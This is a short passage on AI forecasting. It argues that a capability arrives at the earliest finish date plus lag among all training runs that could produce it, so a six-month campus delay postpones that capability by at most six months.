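The finish date therefore limits only some kinds of forecast. If a model needs 10²⁸ FLOP, its developer can't release the finished model before its machines have done that much work. If the question is when AI will reach a certain capability, several different runs might get there, and the first to succeed sets the date:

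**arrival of a capability = earliest of (finish date + lag) over all the runs that could produce it**

A new campus adds more runs to this list. If it opens six months late, the capability arrives later only if no smaller run, better method or rival developer achieves it first. The delay is then at most six months, provided the rest of the original plan stays the same.
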